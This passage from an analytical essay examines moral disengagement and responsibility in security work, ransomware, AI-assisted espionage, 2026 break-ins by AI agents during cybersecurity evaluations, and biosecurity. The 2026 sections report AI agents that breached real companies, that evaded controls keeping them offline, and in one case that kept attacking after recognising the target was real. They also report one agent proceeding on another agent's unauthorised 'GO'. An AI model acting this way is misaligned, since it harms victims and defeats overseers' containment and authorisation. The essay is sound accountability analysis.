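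Age and sex accounted for 19% of the variation in awareness scores, and the eight mechanisms for another 32%. The second column of figures shows how strongly each mechanism predicted awareness with age, sex and the other mechanisms held constant. A negative number means that people who accepted the excuse more readily tended to have lower awareness scores.

| Mechanism | Correlation with awareness | Separate contribution (standardised) |
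|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | −.65 | −.41 |
| Advantageous comparison | −.61 | −.22 |
| Displacement of responsibility | −.59 | −.09 (not significant) |
| Distortion of consequences | −.54 | .07 (not significant) |
| Attribution of blame | −.54 | −.11 |
| Moral justification | −.50 | −.07 (not significant) |
| Euphemistic labelling | −.46 | .15 |
| Dehumanisation | −.46 | .08 (not significant) |

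Hadlington and colleagues suggest that employees of large organisations find it easy to leave security to others. If so, adding an AI tool to the security team could make this more likely by giving everyone one more thing to rely on.

But the statements about diffusion don't quite measure that. Like those on Bandura's scale, they are about who deserves blame. One, for example, is that people can't be blamed for things that are technically wrong when all their friends do them too.

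The mechanisms also overlap heavily. Scores for diffusion and displacement correlated at .82, so few people in the study accepted one excuse and rejected the other. This makes the last column less informative than it looks. The overlap probably explains the result for euphemistic labelling, in which people who more readily give bad conduct a nicer name appear to be better at security, once everything else is equal. In D'Arcy and colleagues' survey, the group of excuses that included displacement and diffusion had the weakest correlation with intended violations, by a small margin.

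Attitudes may explain how a general tendency to make excuses leads to poor security. In Hadlington and colleagues' statistical model, people who morally disengaged more had a lower opinion of security rules and knew less about them. Attitudes accounted for 76% of the relationship between disengagement and security behaviour, and knowledge for 20%. But participants answered everything in a single questionnaire, so the causal order could be different. For example, someone who never learned the rules may break them first and look for an excuse later.

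The behaviour was also self-reported, which raises the same doubt as with the Roman pupils. Employees with low security awareness reported far more misconduct that had little to do with computers, such as deliberately wasting their employer's supplies. This correlation was −.70, stronger than the one for any of the excuses. Some of these employees may simply have had a grievance against their employer.

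### Ransomware offenders

Few criminals will talk to researchers, so Connolly, Arief and colleagues (2023) based *Applying Neutralisation Theory to Better Understand Ransomware Offenders* on nine documents from news outlets and security companies. Most were interviews with alleged offenders, who claimed to work with gangs such as REvil, DarkSide and LockBit. In preliminary results, the researchers identified six excuses, using categories that criminologists had developed from Sykes and Matza's neutralisation theory.

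Four of the interviewees' excuses resemble Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. One interviewee played down the consequences by claiming that a company "always has the ability to pay funds and restore all its data". Another said that victims who offered a tenth of the ransom had only themselves to blame if they got no concessions. A third justified the attacks morally, saying that the problems they caused led people to develop new technology. A fourth compared himself favourably with gangs that attack hospitals and schools.

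The other two excuses were necessity and entitlement. One man said that in the West he would probably have worked in legitimate security and earned good money easily. Connolly and colleagues classed the remark "There is one life and we take everything from it" as entitlement, but the speaker sounds more like a man who isn't troubled by what he does and needs no excuse.

In a later study of nine interviews, Connolly, Borrion and Arief (2025), in *Ransomware crime through the lens of neutralisation theory*, sorted the excuses into four broader groups:

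| What the alleged offenders did | Number out of nine |
|---|---|
| Rejected or reinterpreted society's norms | 8 |
| Blamed their circumstances | 8 |
| Distorted the facts | 5 |
| Blamed their own shortcomings | 3 |

Blaming circumstances is a different way to deny responsibility from pointing to the division of labour. These gangs divide their work between developers, who rent out the software, and affiliates, who use it to carry out the attacks and give the developers a share of the ransom. A developer could say that he only wrote the program, and an affiliate that he only used it, but neither excuse is among the six in the 2023 results.

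Earlier research is mixed on whether hackers deny responsibility. Hutchings's review in *Hacking and Fraud* notes that interviews with Israeli hackers found no evidence of such denial, while another author argued that it was the best-supported excuse for computer crime but did not test this. Some hackers are proud of their skill and may not want to share the credit. If that is common, hackers are unlikely to attribute their actions to the software.

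Hutchings also describes a court case in which the excuse of necessity fits the facts poorly. A man who had overspent on his credit cards defrauded his employer of more than $68,000. Necessity might explain why he started, but within months he was out of financial trouble and was spending money on his new partner's home. He then stopped for about 15 months because he had all the money he wanted, and later started again.

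It is hard to tell whether the ransomware interviewees believed what they said. They spoke to journalists and security companies through online chats, and nobody could verify who they were. They also had a business to promote, since telling the public that victims can always pay and recover their data reassures future victims that paying works. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, found similar language on the web pages where gangs publish stolen data. The gang Cl0p presented itself as a vigilante exposing corruption, and wrote "lesson learn? no." about a company that it said had suffered a second ransomware attack. Cl0p's message may have been sincere, but it was also part of an extortion demand.

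Even if the excuses are sincere, the offenders gave them after their crimes, which leaves open whether they had them beforehand.

### From legal to illegal hacking

In a survey cited by Connolly and colleagues, college students who accepted more excuses for hacking also said they were more willing to deface websites or break into financial and government servers. This held after accounting for their friends' behaviour and their own computer skills. The two excuses that stood out were that the people who condemn hackers are no better themselves and that the hacker deserves what he takes.

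Most students were unwilling to carry out cyberattacks, whether or not they accepted the excuses. Holt and Kilger reported in 2012 that about 13% said they would deface a government official's website in their own country, and about 4% said they would break into a bank's server to take money. Saying yes in a survey also carries no risk and takes no skill.

*To hack or not to hack, that is the ethical question* (Manne, 2026) describes a newer survey of people who might enter the security profession. A team led by the University at Buffalo asked more than 500 undergraduates about their interest in three types of hacking: authorised work to find and fix weaknesses, a grey area that includes political activism, and illegal exploitation for money, revenge or thrills. Students interested in the first type were much more likely to be interested in the other two.

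The researcher Lawrence Sanders worries about "ethical fading", in which people practise their skills in authorised settings until the line between legitimate and illegitimate use blurs. He also thinks people may feel their past good behaviour entitles them to a lapse. Criminologists call a similar excuse the metaphor of the ledger, in which someone sets his good deeds against his bad ones. This excuse has no exact equivalent in Bandura's list of moral disengagement mechanisms.

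The survey compared students' interests, so it doesn't show anyone moving from legal to illegal work. A student who enjoys breaking into systems might find all three types interesting but intend to do only the first. Students were also less interested in hacking if they thought they were likely to get caught, even when the hacking was legal. Since people doing authorised work have nothing to get caught for, some students may not have distinguished between the three types.

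### What does AI add to misuse?

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, which it called GTG-1002, had used its model Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided at a few points in each operation whether to continue and what data to keep. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated or made up findings.

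Those percentages are a poor measure of responsibility. The operators made the decisions that turned the work into an intrusion, and they wanted the result, whereas the companies whose AI agents broke into real systems during tests in 2026 did not. The operators had both control and knowledge, so there is no responsibility gap, even if they carried out few of the steps themselves.

Anthropic's account describes what the operators did, so we can only infer how responsible they felt. Someone who sets an aim and returns hours later to approve the next stage could easily think of the work in between as the machine's. This would resemble setting the dial in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues. But a person who spies for a government may consider it an ordinary job, or a patriotic one. If he needs an excuse, he can use moral justification, as spies could long before AI, and the machine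 may add very little to it.

AI may also remove one excuse, because if it allows two people to do the work of ten, each has fewer colleagues to share responsibility with. But it also removes some people who might object. A member of a hacking team can refuse an order, like the human delegates in the die-roll experiments, and he can also leave or go to the police. An AI model can refuse too, but it won't later inform on the others out of regret for its past work.

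AI could have a bigger psychological effect on people who already partly disapprove of what they are doing. Suppose an employee who means no harm pastes customer records into a chatbot her company has banned. She does it because the approved system takes an hour and the chatbot takes a minute. She can tell herself that the rule is for people who handle really sensitive data, or that everyone in the office does the same. D'Arcy and colleagues' survey makes this plausible because it links burdensome rules to excuses for breaking them, but it predates such chatbots by years.

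### Alerts, code and too little time

Automation bias can explain many careless mistakes with AI tools. But an analyst at a health insurer who knows she isn't checking her alerts and carries on may need an excuse.

It is especially easy to play down the consequences when harm is rare. Suppose a security analyst receives 400 alerts in a night, and an automated tool rates 300 of them harmless but is wrong about one in fifty of those. Each time she closes one of the 300 unread, she can correctly tell herself that it is 98% likely to be fine. If she closes them all, she will have dismissed six real problems by morning. She can mislead herself about the night as a whole without believing anything false about any single alert.

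Someone who uses a tool to estimate whether something is dangerous can tell themselves that the tool made the decision. Dong and Bocian's study of the Delphi program makes this displacement of responsibility plausible, because participants judged their own selfish choice more leniently when the AI had approved it. But Delphi gave a moral verdict, and people may find it harder to treat a technical estimate as permission.

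When a developer asks an AI to write a change, a colleague has to approve it before it goes into the product. Either of them could stop a security flaw by reading the code properly, like the two reviewers who approve a network change. If neither does, the developer can say that review exists to catch mistakes, and the reviewer can say that people should check what they submit. Before AI, the developer had at least typed the code and had probably thought about most of it, but with AI-written code, it is possible that no one has read it.

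The amount of code makes this worse. In a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, code submissions per developer roughly doubled. Suppose a team has 25 hours a week for review. If its submissions rise from 50 to 100 a week, the time for each falls from 30 minutes to 15. The real loss may be smaller, because the new submissions may be shorter, or larger, because reviewers can't ask the developer about reasoning the developer never did.

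A reviewer in that position has less control over what gets through, so she may be right to feel less responsible for any one flaw. She is a little like the drone overseers whose software left them a single working button. She could reject the code, but if she rejected everything she hadn't read, the queue would grow until someone told her to stop. The manager who bought the AI tool without adding review hours has more control over how many flaws get through. If he knows the reviews have become a formality and still counts them as a safeguard, he is negligent too, and he can use the reviewer's approval as his own excuse.

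The reviewer still bears some responsibility, because she could tell the manager that she can no longer read everything, or mark which submissions she has only skimmed. D'Arcy and colleagues found that employees who felt overloaded by security rules accepted more excuses for breaking them, so reviewers with too much code may also begin to make excuses instead of complaining. Doubled output doesn't show that they do, since some may work late and others may approve code unread because they sincerely trust the tests.

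### Which links have researchers measured?

In the table, "measured" means researchers have recorded the excuse in connection with this kind of conduct, "plausible" means related evidence comes from another task, and "speculative" means there is no direct evidence. The remarks are invented, except the ransomware gang's, which paraphrase real ones.

| What the person does | Possible excuse | Mechanism | Status of the link |
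|---|---|---|---|
| An employee shares a password | "The work has to get done." | Moral justification | Measured, for intentions |
| An employee ignores security rules | "Everyone here does." | Diffusion of responsibility | Measured, for self-reported behaviour |
| A ransomware gang locks a company's files | "They can afford to pay." | Distortion of consequences | Measured, as a remark after the crime |
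| The gang refuses a lower ransom | "They brought it on themselves." | Attribution of blame | Measured, as a remark after the crime |
| The gang avoids hospitals | "Others do much worse." | Advantageous comparison | Measured, as a remark after the crime |
| An operator directs an AI to break in | "The model did nearly all of it." | Displacement of responsibility | Speculative |
| An analyst closes an alert unread | "The tool cleared it." | Displacement of responsibility | Plausible |
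| An analyst closes an alert about medical files | "It's a ticket, not a patient." | Dehumanisation | Speculative |
| A developer submits AI-written code unread | "Review will catch it." | Diffusion of responsibility | Plausible |
| A reviewer approves code unread | "I gave it a light-touch review." | Euphemistic labelling | Plausible |

The reviewer's euphemism is plausible because a blunter label reduced cheating in a follow-up study that Nils Köbis described. An approval button labelled "I have not read this code" might have a similar effect, though many reviewers would no doubt get used to it.

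Every measured link in the table concerns conduct that doesn't require AI. Hadlington and colleagues used an awareness questionnaire that had no separate topic for AI tools. Adding one would be easy, but it would still rely on self-reports. For alerts and code reviews, software logs are a better source because they often record who opened a file and for how long.

Several months of logs might show whether a security analyst overlooked an alert or found an excuse not to read it, but one night's log can't. If she opens every alert about medical files in the week of an audit and almost none in the week after, she knows how to check them and when her employer expects it. She may only have been afraid of the auditors, but she could no longer claim that she hadn't noticed the problem.

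## Who accepted responsibility when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had broken in during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

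Within about two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also broken into companies during tests, and OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a Medicare website. Nobody has shown that any developer wanted a break-in, so these incidents don't look like misuse by the developers, though they could still be negligence.

| Incident | Developer of the model | Evaluator (set up the test) | Operator (ran the agent) | Victim |
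|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face and a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| Claude, from April | Anthropic | Irregular and Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular's help | Three unnamed organisations |
| Muse Spark, disclosed in August | Meta | Irregular | Not stated | One unnamed company |
| Gemini, May | Google | Irregular | Irregular | Three unnamed companies |
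| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Services Australia |

### One testing company, several explanations

Irregular, a startup that tests models for several AI developers, asked models to break into a fictional company's computers. The test machines should have had no internet access but did, and Claude, Muse Spark and Gemini each broke into real companies instead. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also did so, in an incident separate from the one at Hugging Face.

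The developers described the same fault differently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and lists checks that both companies could have made. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had believed the websites were part of the test, and the changes she mentioned were ones Irregular had made (Reuters, cited in Telecom Talk, *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*).

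Newspaper reports could blur these distinctions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said Irregular had given the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding", which presents a mistake between the two companies as something Irregular did.

Irregular does seem to have caused the opening by leaving the machines connected. But the developers also had reason to check for one, since they were testing the models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards switched off. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping such models offline was a matter of "basic control measures".

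A misunderstanding between two companies resembles the responsibility gap between the two teams that chose mismatched formats. But here either company could have tested whether the machines had internet access, and refused to start if the machines had access. If so, each company could have prevented the break-ins alone, and this was diffusion of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

The fault was also easy to find once someone looked. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Irregular told the other affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Staff at each developer may have assumed that Irregular was checking, or that another client would have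 noticed a problem. They may also have believed that the machines were offline, in which case they made a mistake but did not shift responsibility to anyone else.

The word "misconfiguration" also leaves out the models' behaviour. One Claude model kept attacking a company after its written reasoning had identified the target as real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the difference suggests that the open connection doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic nevertheless judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). That may be right, but Anthropic sells the models and so has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

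Google went further, saying that its safety checks had worked as intended because Gemini had stopped itself each time, and that it therefore hadn't needed to announce anything. Gemini had already entered three companies' systems before it stopped. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping quiet for months, but if Google first heard from Irregular in late July, it kept quiet for less than two months.

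Irregular looks a little like Elish's moral crumple zone, since it took much of the blame for far larger companies' products. But Elish was describing people with little control over what went wrong, whereas Irregular supplied the test environment. US Senator Blunt Rochester also refused to let Irregular's mistake excuse Meta. In a letter from her office (2026), she put "misconfigurations" in quotation marks and called them unacceptable when the stakes were so high.

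### "Actions that no human directed"

OpenAI had no supplier to blame for the Hugging Face break-in, because it ran the test itself and its agents got round the controls meant to keep them offline. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

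OpenAI's account of what its agents did doesn't shift blame to them, just as a carmaker that says the brakes failed isn't shifting blame to the brakes. OpenAI built these models, and it reported that training had reinforced some of the behaviour. It also admitted that the monitoring it used elsewhere hadn't covered these tests. OpenAI found that this monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

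*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI said the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of the message board.

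Responsibility could easily have diffused here, because several groups each had part of the information and could leave the rest to the others. But an on-call engineer who sincerely thought the agents were contained was misjudging the situation rather than making an excuse.

In the technical report that Axios quoted, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should have". With "should", OpenAI seems to admit that it fell short of a standard, and not only that things might have gone differently. The company may have chosen the different wording deliberately, or different people may have written the two texts.

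The agents' logs include what looks very like displacement of responsibility. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, although no person had authorised anything. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. This isn't evidence that a model has moral standards or feels guilt. OpenAI treats the problem as one of training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

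OpenAI's agents had also used an application belonging to one of Modal's customers along the way. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left a service unprotected and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He may well have been right, but this was also the most convenient explanation for Modal to give.

### Twelve weeks to tell Canberra

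On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent may have been responsible for the break-in, but people at OpenAI decided to wait so long before telling anyone about it.

Emails the government released in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI waited about four more weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after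 the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Kobie in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

The plainest public acceptance of responsibility in any of the five cases came from OpenAI. It published an apology on 29 September, and a week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We should have handled our responsibilities better. We are sorry."

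Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also mentioned the novelty of the situation. Wanting more facts can explain only the delay after OpenAI discovered the breach. Even then, the company didn't need all the facts to warn an agency that its website was vulnerable, and Kwon conceded that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

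Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Since his own company's agent had broken in, this could be what Bandura called attribution of blame. It was also reasonable advice, because Services Australia hadn't detected the intrusion in twelve weeks, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. He had just accepted fault on his company's behalf, which makes it less likely that he was trying to shift blame.

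The government had its own interest in how the incident was described. It commissioned a rapid review, which Services Australia and other agencies helped to run. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed that the country's cybersecurity agencies were "among the best in the world". Outsiders can't check Marles's claim or find out whether the review criticised anyone for leaving the email unread.

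Albanese accepted every recommendation and told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the official wording, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" such reporting. The review also asked the government to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. He seems to have wanted to stop companies from using the knowledge condition as a defence. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

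OpenAI will probably face no legal consequences in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. The federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Apologies and costs

| Incident | Cause the developer gave | Public apology | Known costs | What changed |
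|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Misaligned agents, missing safeguards and slow escalation | None in OpenAI's August account | OpenAI delayed training; Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems | OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring, and began setting clearer rules on who can stop a test |
| Claude | A misunderstanding with Irregular | None in Anthropic's July post | Anthropic suspended its cyber tests; victims had to repair their systems | Anthropic promised more monitoring and stricter checks on vendors |
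| Muse Spark | A misconfiguration by Irregular | None in Meta's reported statement | The model altered the victim's internal systems | Irregular cut off internet access; Meta said it was investigating |
| Gemini | Unintended internet access and a mistaken belief about the targets | None in Google's reported statement | Google said there was no harm | Irregular changed its testing |
| Medicare portal | An accident, followed by a response that was "not good enough" | In writing and at the hearing | OpenAI is paying for a large review of past runs; the government had to investigate and secure its systems | OpenAI promised immediate notification; Australia plans a regulator and new laws |

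The companies that made no public apology may have apologised to their victims in private. Their lawyers may also have advised against a public apology. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred", which is as much of an admission as many apologies contain.

OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its search for other incidents and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI chose to spend this money and will benefit from what it learns, whereas Hugging Face did not choose any of the costs it bore. An outside authority could still impose further costs on OpenAI. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios.

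### When does a description become an excuse?

Meta's statement about Irregular, like the benefits officer's remarks, could be accurate and also displace responsibility. An engineer at Meta could repeat it to describe what happened, or to avoid asking why nobody on her own team had tested the connection.

"Misconfiguration" has the same ambiguity. Engineers routinely use it for an incorrect setting, but it becomes a euphemism when it replaces a blunter description, such as "we gave a hacking model internet access and didn't check".

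Public statements can't show which of these is happening, because moral disengagement occurs in a person's mind, and engineers, lawyers and press officers may all have changed a company's statement before it was published. A lawyer who deleted an apology may have felt dreadful about the break-in, and an executive can apologize without feeling anything. The statements are evidence of where a company wants the public to place responsibility.

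Records made before the break-ins would be better evidence. A contract or test plan could show whose job it was to confirm that the machines were offline. If a developer's engineer wrote in May that she hadn't checked but assumed Irregular had, she knew a check was needed and left it to someone else. The on-call notes from 27 June might show whether OpenAI's staff thought the agents were contained or expected another team to deal with them.

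Investigators could also compare a company's public statement with its internal review. If Meta's review listed several failures by Meta and its spokesperson mentioned only Irregular's, then at least some people at Meta knew the company was also at fault. The omission would be public relations rather than self-deception.

Anthropic's position is harder to classify because it took on the work of preventing a repeat without saying how much of the fault was its own. It said that many factors had contributed, but that "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A blameless postmortem is an engineering practice in which investigators ask what allowed a mistake rather than who made it, so that staff will report problems freely. That is sensible inside a company, but the organisations Anthropic's models broke into could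 fairly ask it to say how much of the fault it accepts.

### The companies' side

The companies can point out that much of this is known only because they disclosed it. Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently their choice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

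OpenAI also paused some training of the models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent report on the agents' behaviour. Anthropic arranged to discuss a review in which METR would have access to every transcript. People who had fully convinced themselves that the agent or the contractor was to blame would have had less reason to take these steps, although fear of regulators and customers might have been enough.

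Some companies deserve more credit for disclosure than others. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own after OpenAI's announcement and published within days of finding them. OpenAI came forward about the Hugging Face incident after Hugging Face had gone public. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) after The Information had reported it, and Google did the same after the Wall Street Journal reported on its incident. In Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), NPR's reporter called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

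Most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own statements. Critics know that its staff missed warnings in May and June because the company said so, while nobody outside Meta can say whether Meta's staff missed any. If the public blames companies for the faults they admit, those that say the least will be blamed the least, and the next company to find a break-in in its logs will know this when it decides what to disclose.

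## How could AI tools weaken responsibility in biosecurity work?

In the break-ins of 2026, an AI developer and its testing company could each assume that the other had checked an internet connection. A biology experiment usually involves more than two parties. A scientist proposes it, a university reviews it, a funder pays for it, and a company may make the DNA for it. If an AI tool helps design the experiment, the tool's developer becomes one more party for the others to rely on.

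Biological research is often dual-use, because knowledge that helps scientists treat a disease may also help someone spread one. Biosecurity means preventing such deliberate harm, whereas biosafety means preventing accidents.

### What life scientists say about their own responsibility

No published study appears to have measured moral disengagement in life scientists, but there is some evidence about how responsible they feel. *Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) analysed answers from 127 researchers at an American university who worked directly with DNA or RNA. Most participants answered questions about one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of the laboratory's materials, or the release of information that others could misuse. They said how often they considered that risk in their own laboratory and how often a typical scientist in their field should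 consider it.

| Risk | Agreed that considering it was unofficially their responsibility | Had training on it | Non-faculty who considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 71% | 70% | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 82% | 13% | 1 of 24 |
| Release of information | 93% | 7% | 4 of 22 |

Most of these scientists accepted responsibility for misuse but neglected it anyway, which suggests that they didn't neglect it because they thought it was somebody else's job. But agreeing with a statement about responsibility is easy, and the survey didn't ask how much of the responsibility was theirs. A postdoc could agree and still expect her professor to think about misuse. The professor may not do so either, since only one of the seven faculty members who were asked about deliberate misuse met their own standard for it.

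People can fail to meet that standard without making an excuse. When participants were asked how much harm their laboratory could do if they weren't careful, 71 of 91 answers were "no harm at all" or "a small amount of harm". Many were probably right, but Greene and colleagues point out that most participants had no training on information risks and rarely discussed them, so some may have underestimated the danger. A researcher who says their work is harmless may be right, honestly mistaken or playing down the consequences.

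Participants also found information risks harder to deal with as a project went on, rating the burden at 2.39 out of 5 when designing the research and 3.29 when writing it up. A scientist who has spent two years on an experiment has much more reason to find an excuse for publishing it than she had for starting it. Only seven participants thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks.

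*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites older research in countries including the UK, Kenya and Ukraine which found that practising life scientists knew little about how others could misuse their work. *One Study, Two Paths* describes an older survey by David Resnik and colleagues in which only 7.7% of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. People can't morally disengage from a risk they have never heard of, although they may still be to blame for not knowing about it.

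Scientists have also said whom they would trust to deal with the risk. Before a survey published in 2009, the National Academies held focus groups on who should be responsible for which parts of dual-use research. Most of the scientists who answered the survey wanted their professional societies to write a code of conduct, and a minority supported more federal oversight. Oeschger and Jenal (2018) reported in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* that representatives of Swiss research institutions thought even a formal code was too restrictive, but welcomed education. Scientists know their own work best, but they also have an interest in avoiding outside inspection.

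Some people reject the duty. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may make decisions about research without morally appraising how people are likely to use the results. One possible defence of this view is that others, such as governments, should do this appraisal. A scientist who sincerely believes this isn't morally disengaged when she leaves the appraisal to them. But most of the participants in Greene and colleagues' survey accepted the duty, so they can't use that defence. The defence also works only if somebody else actually does the appraisal.

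### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and went on making them. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Its former deputy head, the physician Ken Alibek, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999).

Alibek recalled that, early in his career, a KGB officer told him about the treaty and said that the Americans, who had also signed it, were lying. Alibek believed him. He had trained to save lives, and the claim let him see weapons work as defending his country, which is what Bandura called moral justification. In 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a weapons programme. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards, though the collapse of the Soviet Union must have given him other reasons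 to go.

A junior worker who believed the cover story about vaccines lacked the knowledge that blame usually requires. Someone more senior could guess the truth and choose not to ask, like the participants in Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictator game experiment who chose not to learn the other person's payoff.

In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. In Alibek's account, a worker removed an air filter and left a note for his supervisor, who didn't copy it into the log. The next shift's manager saw nothing unusual in the log and started the equipment. If that is right, an ordinary failure to pass on a message at a weapons plant killed people who lived nearby.

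Alibek wasn't at the plant, so his account of the filter is second-hand. His account of his own motives has different weaknesses, because he wrote it years later, with a co-author, after changing sides and starting a career in biodefence, where his past made him valuable. He may have remembered the KGB officer's claim as more important than it was because it makes his choice easier to understand. Few people are willing to write memoirs, and colleagues who felt no guilt, or too much, probably never wrote one.

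Biopreparat had to work hard to keep its staff ignorant, but an AI tool can leave a scientist ignorant without anyone intending it, for example by suggesting a design she can't explain.

### One request and five parties

Suppose a scientist at an American university wants a better enzyme for a medical test. She asks an AI tool to suggest changes, applies for a federal grant and plans to order DNA encoding the most promising designs. Her project is almost certainly harmless, but somebody has to confirm that.

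Two new federal policies set out who is responsible. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is roughly work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. In November the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA, which is summarised in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The last column below lists assumptions that people might make, though nobody appears to have studied whether they do.

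| Party | What the two policies require | What it might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Decide whether the work could be dangerous and attest to the answer in writing | The AI tool would have refused anything risky |
| AI tool developer | Nothing | The university and the DNA supplier will check |
| University and its review committee | The university attests that she classified the work correctly; the committee analyses it if it may be dangerous | She knows her own work best |
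| Funder | Review the attestations and look for dangerous work that the others missed | The university has already looked |
| DNA supplier | Verify the customer and screen orders with approved software | A university with a federal grant must have approved the work |

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, an official summary of the July policy, presents this as accountability for everyone involved, because each must review the research and attest that it isn't prohibited. But the attestations aren't independent, because the university attests partly to the scientist's attestation and the funder reviews both. If the scientist decides her enzyme is harmless, the committee may never see it. An independent federal body normally reviews only projects that somebody has already flagged as possibly dangerous, though it may also audit up to a quarter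 of the "not dangerous" attestations each year.

Much therefore depends on the scientist's first judgement, where the AI tool is most likely to matter. If the tool answers her request without a warning, she may take that as a sign that the design is safe. The lack of a warning is a weaker excuse than the Delphi program's approval in Dong and Bocian's study. A tool that never assesses danger won't warn her about any design, and she may not know whether hers makes such assessments.

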